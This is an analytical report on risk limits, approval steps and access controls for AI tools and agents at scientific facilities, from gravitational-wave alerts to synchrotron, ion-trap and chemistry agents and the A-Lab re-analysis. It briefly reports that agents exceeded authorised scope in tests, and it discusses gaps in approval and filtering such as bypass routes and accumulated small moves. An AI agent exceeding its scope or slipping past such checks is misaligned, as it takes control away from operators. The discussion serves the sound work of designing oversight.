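The LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA collaboration sets a total false alarm rate and divides it among its searches. Trevor, Cabourn Davies and colleagues (2026), in *PyCBC Live search for compact binary mergers*, explain that the limit for each merger search was always one false alarm in *N* months, where *N* depends on the number of active searches. According to the collaboration's *Change Log* (2025), *N* was four in November 2023. It later rose to six, which tightened the limit for each search and kept the expected total at one false alarm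 a month. A facility that adds a second or third AI tool could also divide a fixed total among its tools, because separate limits that look reasonable can add up to an unreasonable total.

The first alert goes out automatically within one to ten minutes, before people review it. Instrument scientists and data analysts then confirm or retract it. For mergers that involve a neutron star, they may do this within four hours.

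*GWTC-5.0* (2026), the collaboration's latest catalogue, counts 1,820 candidates between April 2024 and January 2025 that met the limit of two false alarms a day. People examined the 114 significant ones, about one in sixteen, and retracted nine. At one false alarm a month, one would expect about nine or ten over that period. The close match is partly luck, since the detectors were not always running and a retraction is not quite the same as a false alarm. Some noise may also have passed the human check.

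A limit on the false-alarm rate cannot replace human judgment. GraceDB, the collaboration's public database, lists a candidate from 24 June 2024 that the collaboration retracted even though its false-alarm rate, about one in 3.9 years, was well within the limit for mergers.

### Which searches use machine learning

Most of the merger searches use *matched filtering*, comparing the data with a large bank of calculated waveforms. *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues, 2026) names two searches that use neural networks instead, Aframe for mergers and MLy for bursts. Machine learning also helps describe candidates after a search has found them. One classifier estimates whether a merger contains an object lighter than the Sun. Another, described in LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's *GWSkyNet Output Guide*,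 uses the sky map to classify a candidate as signal or noise.

Aframe, a neural network, takes 1.5 seconds of data from the two LIGO detectors and returns a single score. As with the trigger networks at CMS, nobody can tell why a score is high, but the developers can measure how often noise reaches it. They shift the data from one detector by more than the time light takes to travel between the two sites. A real wave then cannot appear in both at matching times, so the shifted data contain only noise. Repeating this with different shifts produces years of signal-free data from a short observing period. The same method gives false-alarm rates for matched filtering, which compares the data with a bank of waveforms, so the collaboration can hold Aframe and matched filtering to the same limit.

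*AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aframe contributed to 23 public alerts. Searches based on waveforms also found all 23. This is reassuring about the alerts, but it also means that the system has not yet handled a public alert from Aframe alone.

Like the fixed rates at CMS, a limit on false alarms does not limit missed events. *A machine learning-enabled search for binary black hole mergers* (2025) reports that Aframe missed GW190814 when run on older data. The signal was about 25 times as strong as the noise, but the lighter of the two objects had at most about three times the mass of the Sun, which was outside Aframe's training range.

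The two errors also trade off very unevenly. In the noise model of Trevor and colleagues, the number of noise candidates above a signal strength *ρ* is proportional to e^(−6ρ), while the number of real signals is proportional to 1/ρ³. To double the number of real signals, a search has to lower its cut by a factor of 1.26, for example from 10 to 7.94. The noise then increases by a factor of e^(6 × 2.06), or more than 200,000. Reducing false alarms to a twelfth requires raising the cut by only about 0.4, which near a strength of 8 loses roughly 14 percent of the signals. A strict limit is therefore worth the lost signals here, but the station can't assume that its own classifier has a similar trade-off.

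### Who pays for a wrong alert

BTSbot, a neural network, picks out likely supernovae, or exploding stars, for the Bright Transient Survey, which uses images from the Zwicky Transient Facility in California. It can also request a follow-up observation from a telescope without human approval.

The difference makes sense given the consequences of an error. A wrong choice by BTSbot wastes a slot on a telescope whose operators have agreed to take such requests, and the observation will usually reveal the mistake. If BTSbot misses a bright supernova, it can still catch it later, because these explosions stay visible for weeks and the survey returns to the same part of the sky every few nights. Both errors do little harm, and most of that harm falls on the survey itself.

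A false gravitational-wave alert can divert telescopes worldwide, and their owners have no say in how the searches work. If an alert is missed, astronomers can permanently lose the chance to observe light from the merger. The gravitational-wave data remain in the archive, unlike the data from a discarded collision at CERN. According to LIGO, a full analysis after the first part of the latest observing run found 128 significant events, around 50 percent more than the real-time searches had announced.

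The collaboration publishes the false-alarm rate, the probability that the source is real and the likely type of source. It leaves recipients to decide how to respond and does not try to guess the consequences of a false alarm for each of them. *How to Respond to Different Astrophysical Alerts*, the GRANDMA telescope network's instructions, shows how one recipient decides. If two black holes merge more than 200 megaparsecs away (about 650 million light-years), or the area of sky that may contain the source is larger than 200 square degrees, GRANDMA uses only two groups of telescopes for 24 hours. It uses the whole network only if somebody reports a visible counterpart.

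Automation is acceptable but not required when mistakes do little harm. In the ATLAS sky survey (not the CERN detector), a program ranks possible discoveries from 0 to 10, and volunteers and scientists decide what to do with them. The *Eyeballer Cheat Sheet* tells them to wait for more data before announcing certain doubtful objects in the public register. Other astronomers rely on the register, so a mistake there would do more harm than wasting a few minutes of telescope time.

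### CERN's limit without a number

CERN sets a qualitative limit in its strategic framework. It accepts failure that people contain, analyse and use to improve the system, but not failure that compromises safety, scientific integrity, trust in the organisation or its reputation.

This is easy to apply to a trial. If the station ran its classifier for a year alongside the existing manual checks, without letting it affect the published record, its failures would be contained, and they would be useful because staff could compare them with the manual checks.

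The line is much harder to apply once readings that the classifier did not flag go into the record. One missed fault of 5 ppm shifts the average by 0.0005 ppm, and nobody would call that a failure of scientific integrity. Two hundred such faults shift it by 0.1 ppm, which is more than ICOS considers safe. The errors become unacceptable somewhere between the two, and CERN's wording does not help to show where. Reputation is even less help, since it depends on who notices the error and what else is in the news.

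CERN's approach does have an advantage over a numerical limit, because it rules out certain consequences whatever their probability, whereas the cost rule can justify almost anything if the probability is low enough. A sensible policy would use CERN's approach to decide which failures need a strict limit, and then set that limit in figures.

Safety engineers use a more demanding rule, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They treat some risks as intolerable and others as too small to need action. They must reduce the risks in between until the effort of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets the Act's rules on high-risk systems this way. This interpretation is open to question, because the Act refers to reducing risks as far as technically feasible, which sounds stricter.

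Suppose the station could catch ten more faults by checking 500 more sound readings. At five minutes each, finding one extra fault would take 50 × 5 = 250 minutes, while staff valued catching a fault at 45 minutes. Under the cost rule they should stop, but under ALARP they should continue unless effort of more than five times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether it does.

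### Setting a limit for other people's risk

The station staff who choose the threshold spend their own time checking false flags, while missed faults harm modellers and satellite teams elsewhere. Even honest staff can settle on a ratio of missed faults to false flags that suits them, because they know how tedious the checking is and have never met the modellers.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against thresholds fixed in advance, but Teichmann points out that the Act gives no figures for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Developers make some of the choices about what levels are acceptable, and standards bodies and regulators are to work out others over time. When a system ranks job applicants, the applicants have the most to lose from bias but do not choose the threshold.

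It would probably be best for ICOS to set the tolerated harm centrally and have the decision threshold set locally. ICOS could ask the modellers and satellite teams how large a bias they can tolerate, and over which period, then give every station the same figure in ppm. Each station knows how large its faults usually are, so it could convert that figure into a tolerated error rate. Whoever runs the classifier would then find the score threshold that meets that rate.

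As with the gravitational-wave alerts, the Carbon Portal could publish the classifier's calibrated probability next to each unflagged reading, so that users could apply their own threshold. A team looking for tiny trends might drop every reading above 0.02, and a teacher who needs a graph for a lesson could keep them all. This would require more work from users, many of whom would never look at the column. It also works only where people can opt out of the risk. A scientist who loses beam time because an AI agent damaged a magnet can't choose a stricter threshold afterwards, so users of shared machines, or their representatives, need a say in the threshold beforehand.

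### Can anyone set a number for text?

All these methods need a list of possible errors and a way to count them. A classifier can be wrong about a reading in two ways, with a false positive or a false negative. A language model that summarises a paper can invent a reference, reverse a result, omit an important caveat, or give a misleading impression even when every fact is right. Two careful readers may not agree on how many errors the summary contains, let alone how serious they are.

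Some errors in a text can be counted, such as invented references, numbers that do not match their source, and programs that fail a test, so staff can set limits for them. For invented references in a published paper, the sensible limit is zero. Looking up a reference takes a minute, while an invented one can embarrass an institute for years, so the author should check every reference.

Even when errors can be counted, showing that they are rare takes many tests. If an assistant completes *n* independent tasks without an error, its true error rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3/n. Passing all twenty of the station's monthly test tasks therefore only rules out error rates above roughly 14 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 error-free tasks that resemble what staff actually request. A vendor's benchmark made up of exam questions cannot replace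 these tests if the station needs plotting code.

I don't think an error rate would mean much for the rest of a text, such as its emphasis or the quality of its argument. An arbitrary figure like "95 percent accurate" would be worse than none, because it looks like a measurement. Staff can instead limit the consequences of errors, as CERN does. The station could require staff to compare every summary with the original before sending it out, and could bar values from a chatbot from the record. Breaches of these rules would be easier to identify than breaches of most percentage limits for prose.

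## Permitted conditions of use: data, access rights and approval

Conditions of use are the last of the three limits that ICOS wants staff to define in advance. They cover who may use an AI system, with which data, tools and access rights, and with whose approval, while the scope covers what the system is for. For example, a rule that staff must compare a chatbot's summary with the original before sending it out is a condition of use rather than a risk threshold, because it does not limit the number of errors.

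A use can be within scope but take place under the wrong conditions. The assistant at the invented station has approval to write code that plots published data. If it runs that code on the computer that stores the raw readings, with permission to change files there, a bug could overwrite a month of measurements. A use can also meet every condition but fall outside the scope, as when a technician with the right account and permissions asks the assistant which readings to drop.

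### Confidential data and outside companies

ICOS leaves most conditions to its staff but sets one itself, which forbids them to share non-public, confidential or private information with externally hosted AI services. A station scientist may paste published CO2 values into an external chatbot, but not a colleague's draft paper, a job application or the password of the data logger. The rule barely restricts work with the measurements, because ICOS publishes provisional data every day. It restricts office work more, because much of that text is not public.

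The policy does not specify what "externally hosted" is external to. If a university that runs a station also hosts a language model on its own servers, the model is presumably internal for the station's staff but arguably external for a colleague at another institute in the network. ICOS has close to 180 stations and many host organisations, so it would do well to settle this in its practical guidelines.

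Facilities have two common ways to give staff a language model without sending them to a public website. One is a local model, which runs on the facility's own computers. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Advanced Light Source, the synchrotron in Berkeley. It runs on a graphics processor inside the control-room network, so requests need not leave the laboratory. A local model also changes only when someone at the facility replaces it, which removes one source of drift.

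The other way is to use a gateway. The laboratory in Berkeley manages one called CBorg, which forwards requests to the outside companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hellert and colleagues use it to reach more advanced models than they can run locally. A gateway lets a laboratory control who sends requests, keep a log and agree terms with the vendors, all in one place. But the text still reaches an outside company. Read literally, the ICOS rule forbids sending unpublished data through such a gateway just as it forbids pasting them into a browser, regardless of the contract.

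Fermilab, the particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, takes a similar position. In *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) advise against sharing sensitive data with external services and suggest self-hosted or isolated models instead.

Software that switches between models automatically can also break a data rule. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) bases its recommendations on the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. When software switches to a local model because the preferred service is unavailable, the paper recommends that the switch be visible to the user or require approval. Switching to a local model does not threaten confidentiality, although nobody may have tested that model for the task. If the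 software is instead set to switch from a local model to a vendor's, a crash of the local server could send confidential text to the vendor without anybody having decided to send it.

Agents that keep notes between sessions can also leak confidential information. If an assistant summarises a confidential proposal for one scientist and stores the summary, it could later use that summary to answer another scientist's question. Du and colleagues therefore recommend checking access rights whenever the system retrieves a note, so that a summary is never easier to access than the original record.

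### From a typed request to a moving magnet

Access rights matter most when an AI agent can change a machine's settings. The control system of the Advanced Light Source has more than 230,000 channels, each the address of a measurement or setting, such as the current in a particular magnet. More than 40 beamlines lose at least half an hour, and sometimes several hours, whenever the beam is interrupted.

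Hellert and colleagues demonstrated their Accelerator Assistant on insertion devices, which are magnets with an adjustable gap that produce X-rays for the beamlines. They wanted to know whether the height of the electron beam at a given gap depends on whether the gap is opening or closing, an effect called hysteresis. The task went through six steps:

1. **Request.** The user logs in under their own name and describes the task in ordinary English. Here the assistant had to look up the largest and smallest gap of each device over the past three days, then move each device from one to the other and back. The user asked for 30 points across the range, a five-second wait after each move and five measurements of the beam size at each point.
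2. **Written plan.** A language model condenses the request into a task description and selects the relevant tools. It then writes a complete plan that lists the steps and the results each step needs from earlier ones. No tool runs until the plan exists, so people can inspect it first.
3. **Search for channels.** An agent translates phrases such as "ID gap" into exact channel names. It searches a database of about 10,000 important channels and can use only a fixed set of queries to do so.
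4. **Generated script.** The language model describes what the script should achieve, then the format of the results, and only then writes the code. Another program checks the code, which runs in an isolated environment and can only read data by default.
5. **Approval.** An operator must approve all write access to the control system, meaning any access that can change a setting.
6. **Stored record.** The system saves the code, results, plots and logs, so that others can retrace what happened or repeat it.

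The assistant wrote three scripts. The first found the limits of each gap, the second ran the sweep and was the only one that had to move anything, and the third plotted the results. The plots showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists had expected.

The sweep took about an hour. Preparing it took a few minutes, compared with several hours for an expert writing the script by hand. Hellert and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold gain. If the expert needs five hours and the assistant three minutes, preparation is 100 times as fast, but the whole job shrinks from six hours to 63 minutes, a little less than a sixfold gain. If an operator then spends half an hour reading the script carefully, preparation takes 33 minutes and is only about nine times as fast as by hand. The paper does not give the time spent on review.

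A single demonstration cannot show how often the assistant fails. One success in one attempt rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above 95 percent. The developers also chose the task. A script that read a channel unrelated to the magnets would also have found no hysteresis, so somebody has to check the channel names even if the plot looks right. It would be more useful to know how many plans operators rejected over several months, and why.

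"Approval of every write" is also probably less strict than it sounds. The operator appears to approve the script that does the writing, not each movement, and a sweep of 30 points in each direction involves about 60 moves per device. Even under this cautious arrangement, a person therefore approves a small set of actions in advance.

### Who may change what

The recommendations from the Advanced Photon Source treat an agent as a "fallible operator". An agent prompted to keep a motor within 10 millimetres may misread the prompt, so Du and colleagues want to restrict what it can access.

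Their most robust measure is another kind of gateway, placed between the agent's computer and the control system. It gives the agent access only to a named list of channels, which are read-only unless a particular workflow needs to write to one. Changing the agent's code doesn't lift the restriction. At the invented station, an agent that ran the weekly calibration of the CO2 analyser with reference gases could read every temperature and pressure, but write only to the valves of the gas cylinders.

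A facility can also give the agent a few complete operations instead of many small commands. Du and colleagues propose a tool that takes an image at a given place, with fixed code moving the motors, opening the shutter and reading the detector in the right order. The agent then cannot leave the shutter open by omitting a command, although it can still choose the wrong place. At one beamline, a scientist asked for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary visible in an overview image. The agent fitted a line to the boundary, calculated its centre and sent a single scan command.

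These measures are harder to apply to the accelerator itself. Each beamline is a separate instrument, but the storage ring at the Advanced Photon Source has one control system with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on it. Most agent use there is read-only. Where an agent may write, the software checks each command against a list of allowed channels and their limits. To measure beam quality in the injector, the agent chooses the configuration for an existing routine and starts it, but does not write the scan code. This is less flexible than the approach in Berkeley, but the person who approves the measurement already knows the code.

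An agent's access can also depend on who is using it. Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026), in *Lightfall*, describe control software in testing at one beamline of the Advanced Light Source. Its agent has the rights of whoever has logged in, so a staff member's agent can set devices and abort scans while an ordinary user's cannot. Programs outside Lightfall can request to join, and the software rejects the request unless the user accepts it within a short time. An accepted program can act with the user's authorisation until the session ends, and a user who lets in an analysis tool may not remember hours later that it can still move motors.

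Two authorised users can also interfere with each other. Du and colleagues recommend a lock that only one person or program can hold at a time. They describe a tool server, BAIT MCP, that achieves much of this effect without a separate lock. It sends each write command to the software that runs the scans, which can carry out only one such operation at a time and rejects the command if a scan is running. The agent therefore cannot move a motor during a scan, but a technician using another program still can.

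The BAIT MCP server has no approval step. Its developers left approval to the software that runs the agent, so that operators would see all requests in one place. If a facility connects the server to agent software that also lacks an approval step, the agent can move hardware without review. Each component would work as designed, so the person who sets the conditions of use has to check how they work together.

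### Interlocks, not agents, enforce the physical limits

Pandolfi and colleagues state that Lightfall's agent and its tools are not part of the safety envelope, the systems that a facility relies on to prevent injury and damage. That protection comes from the motor controllers, with their range limits and end stops, and from separate systems that guard radiation areas. These controllers and systems refuse an unsafe command whether an agent or a person sends it. Lightfall asks the user to confirm large motor moves only to reduce mistakes and to make clear afterwards who approved what.

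The other facilities also enforce limits outside the agent. Du and colleagues would put limits on travel, speed and exposure into the firmware or the control system where possible, and otherwise into fixed tool code. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a server enforces the limits on a coating machine, and the agent has no safety logic of its own. AI developers reported in 2026 that agents had exceeded their authorised scope in tests, so a facility should not rely on an agent to stay within a limit that exists only in its instructions.

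Engineers still have to work out the right limits. At the station, each reference-gas valve can safely open on its own, but opening two at once would mix the gases and spoil the calibration. An interlock that checks the valves one by one would allow this, so Du and colleagues also list forbidden combinations of instrument states.

A system for an experiment at Duke University has the most detailed checks. The experiment traps single ions (charged atoms) with electric fields and controls them with lasers. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent write its own control programs but placed a filter between the agent and the equipment.

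The filter first searches each script for forbidden commands. It then runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer and records every operation the script would carry out, such as setting a voltage or a laser frequency. The filter blocks the script if any value is outside the operator's limits for that device. It also blocks any script that uses a device without defined limits, and refers it to a person. A script that passes receives a digital token that is valid only once and only for that exact call, so the agent cannot get approval for one script and run another.

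People authorise sensitive operations and calls to instruments that the simulator does not cover, and their authorisation tokens can allow repeated use. The agent has no access to the most hazardous equipment. The filter rejects any script that operates a high-voltage gas doser, and the oven that supplies the atoms is not connected to the agent.

The simulator always reports that the detector has counted no light, so if a script does one thing when an ion is bright and another when it is dark, the simulator follows only the dark case. With ten such measurements, the script could take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and the filter would have checked only one. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the guarantee to scripts whose operations do not depend on a measurement made during the run. Their calibrations do not need operations that depend on such measurements, but other experiments do.

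To save time, the filter stores the result of each simulation and does not simulate an identical script twice. If operators tighten a limit, they have to cancel the stored result by hand, or a script that passed under the old limit can still run.

Unlike a true interlock, the filter stops only commands that pass through it. During the first deployment, the developers kept open a separate route that bypassed it.

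### One approval for a whole campaign

A chemistry laboratory in Toronto gave its agent more freedom. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which of six oxidising systems best turned a simple compound into a dye. Chemists prepared 28 small wells by hand, with four doses of each oxidiser and four controls. The agent decided which well to measure next on an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and identifies them by mass.

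A researcher approved the campaign once, fixing the objective, the measure of success, the method, the volume and number of injections, and the permitted wells. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent could choose, submit and interpret measurements without further approval, while software checked each request against the approved limits. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

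The agent made 465 tool calls in the main workspace, and the software refused or deferred 12 (2.6 percent). Three would have queued a well that was already waiting, and three repeated an identical call. Two conflicted with another session on the instrument, and two tried to create a campaign that already existed. One came when the queue was full, and one before the researcher had enabled the agent. Fixed code is good at catching clerical mistakes like these, but they do not show how the system would handle a dangerous request. Liu and colleagues note that their checks do not assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous, and they never used the emergency stop during the campaign.

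The approval process failed because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The new limit went straight into the database, outside the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

Besides affecting cost, a generous injection limit may make an agent slower to find what the researcher wants. Liu and colleagues later ran the agent on the stored data with different limits. With tighter limits, it typically measured the best well at around the seventh injection. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st. They ran the 28-injection version only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

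The systems differ mainly in what a person has to approve:

| System | What a person approves | What restricts the agent otherwise | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator Assistant | Scripts that can change a setting | Read-only access by default; limits in the control system | Local, or external through a gateway |
| Lightfall | Large motor moves and disruptive aborts | The user's access rights; limits in the motor controllers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
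| Trapped-ion system | Sensitive calls and those the filter cannot judge | A simulated check of each script against limits for each device | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Chemistry agent | The campaign, once | Approved wells, method and number of injections | Claude Opus 5 |

As the last column shows, three of the four systems use commercial models from Anthropic. Under the ICOS rule, a station could give such an agent unpublished data only if the model ran on internal servers.

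### Fermilab's more cautious advice

Fermilab would not currently give a language model as much freedom as the chemistry agent. Miceli and colleagues advise treating everything a language model produces as a suggestion that needs human oversight and testing. They want staff to use these models to support their daily work rather than rely on them as autonomous agents. Code from a language model should go through version control and peer review like any other code.

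The same Fermilab memo proposes another kind of automation, software that scans settings and optimises the beam by itself. Such a program uses a method that experts have chosen and tested, whereas a language model may devise a new method for each request.

The Accelerator Assistant partly fits this advice, since a script that changes settings remains a suggestion until an operator approves it. But approval does not replace testing, because an operator can read a script without noticing that it moves the wrong device, and learn this only from a trial run. The chemistry agent does not fit the advice, because its choice of the next well takes effect without anyone looking at it. Following Fermilab's advice would have required a person to approve each measurement, including during the 8 hours and 27 minutes when the researcher sent no messages.

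### Delay, fatigue and errors within the limits

The amount of work approval creates depends on which actions need it. If each approval took 30 seconds, approving all 465 calls by the chemistry agent would have taken almost four hours. Most of those calls did not start a measurement, and approving only the 20 injections would have taken ten minutes. Waiting for approval is a bigger problem than the work of giving it, because an instrument that needs a signature during the night stands idle until someone is awake to sign.

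Frequent requests also make people less attentive. Someone asked to approve all 465 calls would have seen about 38 acceptable requests for every one the software refused, and would probably have begun to click without reading. Requiring approval for read-only queries can therefore make the system less safe, because it uses up attention the operator needs for commands that move something.

Another weakness of approving actions one at a time is that small steps can add up. Lightfall requires confirmation when a motor move exceeds a set distance. If that distance were one millimetre, ten moves of 0.9 millimetres would take the motor nine millimetres without confirmation, unless the software also limited the total. A campaign limit handles this better because it applies to the total across actions.

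Neither form of approval reliably catches an error within the permitted limits. A scientist asked Lightfall's agent to build a control panel for moving samples, and the agent had to match everyday names to the right motors. It marked one doubtful match for checking, but assigned the control called "LL Z" to the wrong device without warning. The scientist noticed and corrected the mistake. Otherwise, someone could have moved the wrong part of the apparatus while every motor stayed within its range.

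In the trapped-ion experiment, the agent worked on cancelling magnetic noise from the power line, which makes the ion lose its quantum state. The operator spotted misleading curve fits that would have made the ion's state seem to last longer than it did. The filter blocked nothing because no voltage was too high. Wang and colleagues built the filter to protect equipment, not to judge whether an experiment makes sense.

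The station's calibration agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose it opens the valve to a cylinder with 415 ppm of CO2 but mistakes it for the one with 410 ppm. It would then subtract 5 ppm from every reading until the next calibration. If a technician noticed after one day, 24 wrong hourly readings would already have lowered that month's average by 24 × 5 / 720 = 0.17 ppm. An operator asked to approve the command "open valve 2" would probably have approved it, unless they remembered which cylinder was attached. The request would be more helpful if it showed the cylinder's serial number and certified value next to the command.

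The choice between the two forms of approval should therefore depend on the worst that can happen within the limits. If the chemistry agent had wasted all 20 injections, at the 15 minutes each that Liu and colleagues assume in their simulations, it would have lost five hours on one instrument. One approval for the whole campaign is reasonable when the possible loss is that small. At the Advanced Light Source, a bad setting that interrupts the beam for half an hour takes a total of 20 hours from 40 beamlines, most of it other people's time. It makes sense there for an operator responsible for the whole machine, rather than the scientist who wants the result, to approve every script.

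Most facilities will need both approvals that cover repeated runs and approvals for a single action. The station could let its agent read data freely and run the tested calibration routine every week for six months on one approval, with a limit on the number of runs and the amount of gas. A new sequence of valves would need separate approval each time. The approval should name the analyser, the cylinders and the version of the routine, and end when any of them changes. Du and colleagues likewise want each approval to apply to a specific target and change, and they want the software to check the approval again just before acting.

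Staff also need a quick way to amend an approval. If a technician finds on a Friday afternoon that the agent needs two more calibration runs, the owner of the use should be able to approve a new limit within minutes, and the record should show both names. If the only official route is a form that takes until Tuesday, someone with database access will change the limit directly in the database.

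## Reviewing outputs for reliability and validity

Because the calibration agent mixed up the gas cylinders, every reading is 5 ppm too low. If staff fed the analyser the same air ten times, they might still get ten values within 0.05 ppm of each other. The readings are reliable, because they repeat, but invalid, because they don't match the CO2 in the air. Averaging the ten values would reduce the scatter but not the 5 ppm error. Reviewers who tested only reliability would approve these readings.

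### Why repeated runs test only reliability

Suppose staff ask the language-model assistant for code that averages the readings by hour of the day. The data files use Coordinated Universal Time, but the code treats the timestamps as local time, so the daily cycle in the plot is an hour off. If the same error appears in 19 runs out of 20, staff who repeat the request will see near-perfect agreement. This agreement shows that the model's code consistently treats the timestamps as local time, but it doesn't show which time the files use.

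Asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer helps only when the model usually gets that question right. If a model choosing between two answers is right in 60 percent of independent runs, the majority of 21 runs will be right about 83 percent of the time. If it is right in only 40 percent of runs, the majority will be right about 17 percent of the time, which is worse than asking once. Staff who don't already know the answer cannot tell which kind of question they have asked. Turning off the randomness in the model's output doesn't help, because the model then only repeats one answer.

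Rewording a question is a stricter test of a model's answer than repeating it. The European Commission guidelines warn that models may align their answers with what the user seems to believe. A technician could ask why a reading is faulty and then, in a new session, why the same reading is sound. If the model accepts the premise both times, its answers are no evidence about the reading. If it gives the same assessment both times, the answer is more reliable, but it still comes from one model with one set of training data.

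The station's classifier is a fixed program that always gives the same score to the same reading. It passes a repeat test automatically, so nearly all of the review has to focus on validity.

| Check | Property | Example at the station | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Reliability | Send the assistant the same request ten times | An error that occurs every time |
| Changed wording | Reliability | Reverse the question or the order of the options | An error the model makes however staff ask |
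| Reference standard | Validity | Measure gas with a certified CO2 content | Errors at other concentrations, or a mislabelled cylinder |
| Independent measurement | Validity | Compare a reading with a flask sample | Errors that both methods share |
| Held-out data | Validity | Test the classifier on labelled readings kept out of its training | Wrong labels and new kinds of fault |
| Expert re-analysis | Validity | Have a specialist judge the raw data without seeing the classifier's verdict | Whatever the raw data do not show |

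An independent measurement must not be prone to the same error as the measurement it checks. A second analyser on the same leaky inlet would give the same false value as the first and so appear to confirm it.

### How A-Lab identified its products

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, shows what can happen when software judges its own results. It mixes and heats powders, analyses the product and decides what to try next. Its developers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with colleagues from Google DeepMind, described it that November in the *Nature* article *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). According to Chemistry World (2024), they reported that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71 percent, in 17 days of independent operation.

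The targets came from databases of calculated crystal structures. Szymanski and colleagues picked compounds that the calculations predicted to be stable, or nearly so, and that had no entry in the main database of experimentally determined crystals. To find out whether a product was the target, A-Lab went through these steps:

1. A machine directed X-rays at the powder. Crystals scatter X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which depend on how their atoms are arranged, so the resulting pattern of peaks works like a fingerprint.
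2. A neural network compared the pattern with those of known substances and of the target. It had trained on 200 simulated patterns for each substance. The target's patterns came from its calculated structure, because A-Lab had no measured pattern for it.
3. The software ran 100 versions of this network, each with a random half of its connections switched off. It chose the substance that the most versions named, and used the share that agreed as its confidence.
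4. Another program carried out a *Rietveld refinement*. It adjusted a model of the crystals, including their dimensions and the proportion of each substance, until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one as closely as possible.
5. If the target made up more than half of the product, A-Lab counted a success. Otherwise it tried another recipe until it ran out of options.

The confidence in the third step measures reliability. All 100 versions came from one network with one set of training patterns, so if that network cannot distinguish two substances, the versions probably cannot either, and 95 of them could agree on the wrong answer.

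A-Lab also set its pass mark in advance, as ICOS would want. But the same software calculated the percentage and applied the 50 percent pass mark, so an error in the refinement could turn a failure into a success without anyone noticing.

### What the re-analysis found

Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised doubts about the X-ray analysis. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It covered the original 41 products and two more that A-Lab's developers had obtained by regrinding and reheating failed samples. Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the 43 was a new material.

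They looked most closely at the 36 products in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample, and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
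| The identification is correct, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The most common error concerns how metals are arranged in a crystal. In many crystals, two metals share the same set of positions, which they can fill in a fixed pattern (ordered) or at random (disordered). A-Lab's targets were ordered because ordered crystals are much easier to calculate, but many were ordered versions of known disordered compounds. To claim a new material, A-Lab's developers would have had to show that the metals were actually ordered.

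X-rays could show whether one oxide of magnesium and nickel was ordered. The ordered version should produce an extra peak at an angle of about 21 degrees, and the measured pattern had no such peak. Leeman and colleagues therefore identified the product as a member of a disordered series that chemists had studied for years.

The predicted and known versions of a compound of lead, tin and antimony have almost identical calculated patterns, so repeating the same method could not have distinguished them. Leeman and colleagues could explain the data with two known substances, which they considered more likely than a new one. Five of the 36 products belong to the family of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians already used.

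The underlying mistake was to look only for confirmation. A-Lab's software checked whether the target could explain the pattern, and often it could. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also check whether known materials, including leftover ingredients and likely by-products, could explain the pattern. Even an excellent fit is not proof, since different structures can produce the same pattern.

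The test for novelty had a similar gap. The Materials Project, one of the databases that supplied the targets, contains no disordered compounds, so a target could look new there even though chemists had known its disordered version since the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues didn't have the original measurements in digital form, so they reconstructed them from published graphs, which lowered the quality. They also had to estimate some properties of the instrument, and they do not claim their fits are definitive. These limitations matter little where a strong peak is missing from a model, but more where two explanations fit almost equally well.

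### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work with Yan Zeng, answered Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he readily accepted that a person could do the Rietveld refinements better than A-Lab's software had. He added that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he offered further data to confirm that A-Lab had made the compounds. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes these data as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. Such evidence would not settle the main dispute, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound can contain the same elements in the same proportions.

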